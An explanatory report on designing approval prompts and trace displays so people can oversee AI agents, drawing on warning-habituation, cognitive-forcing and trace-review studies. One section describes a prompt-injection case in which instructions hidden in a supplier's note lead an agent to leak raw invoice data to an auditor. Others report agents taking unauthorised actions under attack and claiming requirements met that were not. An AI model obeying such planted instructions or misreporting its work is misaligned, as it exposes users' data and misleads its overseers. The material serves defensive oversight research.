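If people stop attending to a warning because it matches one they remember, a warning that keeps changing should hold their attention for longer. Anderson and colleagues tested this in 2015 in two experiments, one using brain scans and the other tracking mouse movements. In both, people habituated substantially less to changing warnings than to ordinary ones. The same research group began with 12 variations and kept the four that held attention best in the scans: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, a jiggle, and a zoom that makes the warning grow.

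In a three-week trial with an app store, Vance and colleagues used 16 variations of a warning, half of them animated, and gave each student a new set of four every four days. Students still rejected risky apps less often over time, but the changing warnings slowed this decline. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a rejection by about 1.2%, compared with 2.7% if the warnings never changed. People could therefore see a little over twice as many changing warnings before becoming equally careless.

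That is a useful gain for students who saw fewer than five warnings a day, but varying the appearance of prompts does not replace showing fewer of them. Suppose a developer saw 50 prompts a day, her attention did not recover overnight, and the same rates applied. With unchanging prompts, her rejections of risky requests would fall from 87% to 55% in less than two days, a drop that took three weeks among the students. With changing prompts, it would take about three days.

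A jiggle or a red background also doesn't show users which line to read. If every prompt jiggles, including those for folder listings, users can't tell from the movement whether an action is dangerous.

### Making people handle the decisive detail

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tried to draw people's attention to the one line that mattered in a software installation dialog, the publisher's name. They paid people online to review three games. The third game's website opened what looked like a Windows installation dialog, which 2,277 people reached. The publisher shown was "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others.

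With an ordinary dialog, almost as many people installed the software from the fake publisher (61%) as from the real one (63%). When people had to retype the publisher's name first, 60% still installed the genuine software but only 32% installed the fake. When they only had to drag the mouse across the name (*swiping*), the rates were 56% and 36%, but this improvement on the ordinary dialog was not statistically significant.

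Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could later pick out the misspelled publisher from a list, so they had apparently seen the misspelling and gone ahead. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Drawing attention to the decisive detail can't help people who see it but think they are protected.

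In a second experiment, a game asked for permission to store a cookie or to read every file on the computer. Having to retype the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it cut approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. Some people probably decided the game wasn't worth the typing.

The researchers also tried an enforced delay with a yellow highlight that moved towards the important line. Doubling the delay from 5 to 10 seconds lowered approvals of the dangerous request from 27% to 19%, and of the harmless one from 36% to 24%. Each group had only about 35 people, so these figures are rough, but the longer wait seems to have made people less likely to approve either request without helping them tell the two apart.

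In the third experiment, only 14% of people immediately noticed a change in a dialog they had seen many times. The changed line told them to press "No" instead of "Yes" and finish early. Of the people who had to swipe over that line, 58% noticed at once, as did 73% of those who had to retype it. Printing the line in yellow on black had worked well in the first experiment, when people were seeing it for the first time, but after heavy repetition only 15% of those who saw it printed that way noticed the change.

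The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, including the time to learn how to do it, but with practice people soon needed less than five. Swiping still added three or four seconds to each dialog.

Researchers disagree about how well swiping keeps people's attention when prompts are repeated. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions and concluded that swiping and retyping both resisted habituation. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues reran part of that experiment with the original software. The table shows the share of people who responded to the changed line the first time it appeared.

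| Repetitions before the change | Ordinary dialog, 2014 | Swiping, 2014 | Ordinary dialog, 2019 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

Swiping still more than doubled the share who noticed after 20 repetitions, but in the replication its benefit faded as the repetitions increased.

Busse and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 1,236 people and a more realistic dialog, in which the user had to refuse messages from an unknown sender. Twenty repetitions raised the share of wrong answers by 16 percentage points with an ordinary dialog but hardly at all with swiping, which supports the 2014 conclusion. Some people could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents, but lost all of it if they accepted a message they should have refused. The bonus lowered the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points.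 People with something to lose read more carefully, so experiments without stakes may make users look more careless than they are at work.

All these repetitions took place within a few minutes, so none of the three studies shows whether, after six months, a developer would still read the line she swipes over.

### Making people think before they accept advice

*Cognitive forcing* means adding a step that makes a person reason about a decision before seeing or accepting an AI's advice. For example, a radiologist might have to record her own reading of a scan before the software displays its reading, so that she can compare the two. An explanation of the AI's advice leaves this reasoning optional, and people often take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound.

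*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the best-known test of cognitive forcing, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard with 200 people recruited online. Cognitive forcing uses obstacles such as checklists and timers to prevent a quick answer. When a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people did better with such obstacles than with explanations, but they disliked the obstacles.

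People who already tended to reason things through gained the most, so forcing may do the least for users who approve prompts without thinking. The Harvard group later built a system that asks questions to estimate how much a person will rely on the AI and intervenes more with those who rely on it heavily. This could spare careful users some of the annoyance, though anyone wrongly classified as careful would lose an obstacle they needed.

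The evidence on language models is less direct. Communications of the ACM describes a study of 1,000 students using ChatGPT, in which a general willingness to think had more influence than a wish to check the answers' accuracy. The study measured differences between students and did not test a way of making them think.

A timer doesn't ensure that users think while they wait. People in Park and colleagues' experiment could use the wait because the task was simple. A user who has to wait ten seconds at a prompt to approve an agent's unfamiliar script has no estimate of her own to compare, so she may just watch the countdown.

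Asking for a prediction might help more. Before an agent lists the folders it wants to delete, the prompt could ask the developer which ones she expects to see. If she expects "temp" and the list also includes "orders-2023", she has a reason to stop. Mitchell and colleagues propose this kind of commitment for agents, along with questions such as what assumption an approval depends on, but they don't test either. If each answer took 30 seconds, three a day would take a minute and a half and fifty would take 25 minutes, so the method suits only the most serious requests.

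### Stating what an action would complete

A user can read a prompt carefully and still lack the fact that makes the action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. A few steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

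The researchers designed a prompt that supplies the missing connection. It quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the file contains material built from raw invoice rows and that sending the file would give that material to the auditor. These facts come from a separate record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account, and the user can open the events behind each statement. The prompt leaves the user to judge whether the action violates the restriction.

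Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
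| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The log and the consequence prompt contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of how the facts were arranged. After adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence prompt than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence prompt may therefore have been no safer than the log, though it saved about five seconds per decision. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

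Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. Suppose instead that 10 requests in 1,000 are unsafe and that the same rates and median times apply. Compared with the short description, the consequence prompt would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend an extra 4.7 hours deciding. Each extra unsafe action stopped would therefore take roughly an hour and a half and involve 19 needless refusals. The prompt would be worth using for payments to strangers, but clearly not for edits to a draft.

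The statements in the experiment were also always correct. The software that has to produce them flagged 107 of 120 violations when the researchers tested it. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken statement could itself cause automation bias, and they want someone to test whether people catch statements that are deliberately wrong.

The same software could block actions without asking anyone. In tests with an attacker present, one agent took unauthorised actions in 52 of 120 runs without the block and in 6 of 120 with it. It completed 100 ordinary tasks with the block, down only slightly from 104 without it. When a restriction is precise enough for software to check, blocking looks more effective than a well-written prompt. Asking a person is more useful when the software lacks the evidence to decide.

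### Helping people check an agent's trace

After a long task, the user may have to judge a whole trace rather than just one action. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants supervised an agent that browsed the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

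The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements with the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people's reasons for accepting wrong answers also suggest that showing the agent's steps is less helpful. They often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and an agent can follow a reasonable process and still read the wrong price from a page.

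For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and added highlights to the agent's screenshots. People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary trace. They took an average of 230 seconds to recognise a wrong answer, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

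The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. The researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. A designer can avoid this problem by taking facts from a separate record, as Hossain and colleagues did. In their experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the consequence prompt than with the log.

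Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what information it failed to find. An ordinary trace lists what the agent did, so readers have trouble noticing a source the agent never opened.

### Planted errors and rotating reviewers

To find out whether a particular reviewer is still reading, which a better display doesn't show, an organisation can plant errors and count how many she catches. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. This measures her performance and also exposes her to threats far more often than passengers carry them.

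Both effects could be useful in reviewing AI output. Planting errors for reviewers to find is a promising idea, because frequent targets with feedback reduced misses in the experiments, though they also increased false alarms. But the experiments did not test planted errors mixed with real ones in people's everyday work.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output, and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. But one miss is weak evidence of fatigue, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors at her best still misses two in five. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. An organisation would need to plant many errors per person, or combine results across a team, to distinguish fatigue from chance.

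The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are all misspelled names, reviewers may get good at spotting those and still miss invented citations. With agents, the system must stop a planted action from running even if someone approves it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use the results to judge staff, and that people may start trying to improve their scores instead of reviewing well.

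They also suggest an easier measure, which is to track how long reviews take. If reviews get faster while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention, or they may have become quicker with experience. Planted errors could help tell which, because a more skilled reviewer should still catch them.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long or high-stakes reviews among several people. They have not tested these measures on people overseeing agents. The best support comes from older work, such as Jenkins's experiment with 30-second interruptions. In Vance and colleagues' trial, a break of at least a day raised the odds of rejecting a risky app by about as much as 29 unchanging warnings lowered them. If that imprecise estimate is roughly right, a night's rest would more than offset the effect of a day's warnings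 on a student who saw five, but not on a developer who saw a hundred.

When reviewers rotate, each new one has to learn what the agent has done so far and what the user wanted, so someone who takes over every half-hour may be alert but poorly informed. Short breaks avoid this problem, and they are the realistic option for a developer working alone, who has nobody to hand over to.

### A poor approval prompt and a better one

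Suppose the developer who asked for a new date library gets this prompt while her agent is tidying up:

> **Allow this command?**
>
> bash cleanup.sh
>
> Enter: Yes | A: Always allow | Esc: No

The command names a script without showing what it does, and the developer can approve it with the key she uses to send messages. A better version would be:

> **Permanently delete the folder "orders-2023"?**
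>
> Your request: "Replace the shop's date library."
>
> Effect: This script deletes 212 order records. They have no backup.
>
> Unknown: Whether other programs use these records.
>
> View the script | View the steps that led to this request
>
> To delete the folder, type its name: \_\_\_\_\_\_\_\_
>
> Keep the folder (default) | Give the agent a different instruction

| Change | Finding behind it |
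|---|---|
| The exact folder and effect replace the script's name | Exact details went with a drop in unsafe approvals from 55% to 43% in Hossain and colleagues' experiment |
| The prompt quotes the request, states the consequence and links to the evidence | Unsafe approvals were 24% with a prompt like this, though most of the gain came from the facts and not their arrangement |
| It lists what the system could not establish | Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* valued seeing what the agent had failed to find |
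| The user types the folder's name | After heavy repetition, 73% noticed a changed line they had to retype, against 14% with an ordinary dialog, in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment |
| She can give a different instruction | Some participants in the trace studies wanted more choices than accepting or rejecting |
| "Always allow" is gone and refusal is the default | Users have created rules far broader than they needed, and stray key presses have approved deletions |

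The user should type the folder's name rather than a fixed word such as "DELETE". She could learn to type a fixed word as automatically as she presses Enter, but the name is different each time and is the detail she needs to check. Typing the name doesn't guarantee a good decision, since some people retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and still installed the software.

No experiment has tested all these changes together, and some could interfere with each other. The prompt is longer, and a user who has to type a folder's name may concentrate on spelling it and skip the line about backups. A team could compare versions of the prompt by planting a few requests to delete the wrong folder and counting how many people approve them.

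The better prompt would also fail if it appeared for every command, because people would look for a way to turn it off. The system must be able to work out what the script will delete, for example by running it on a copy of the files. If it can't, the designer should list the effect under "Unknown", because users who read carefully are the most likely to act on a false statement.
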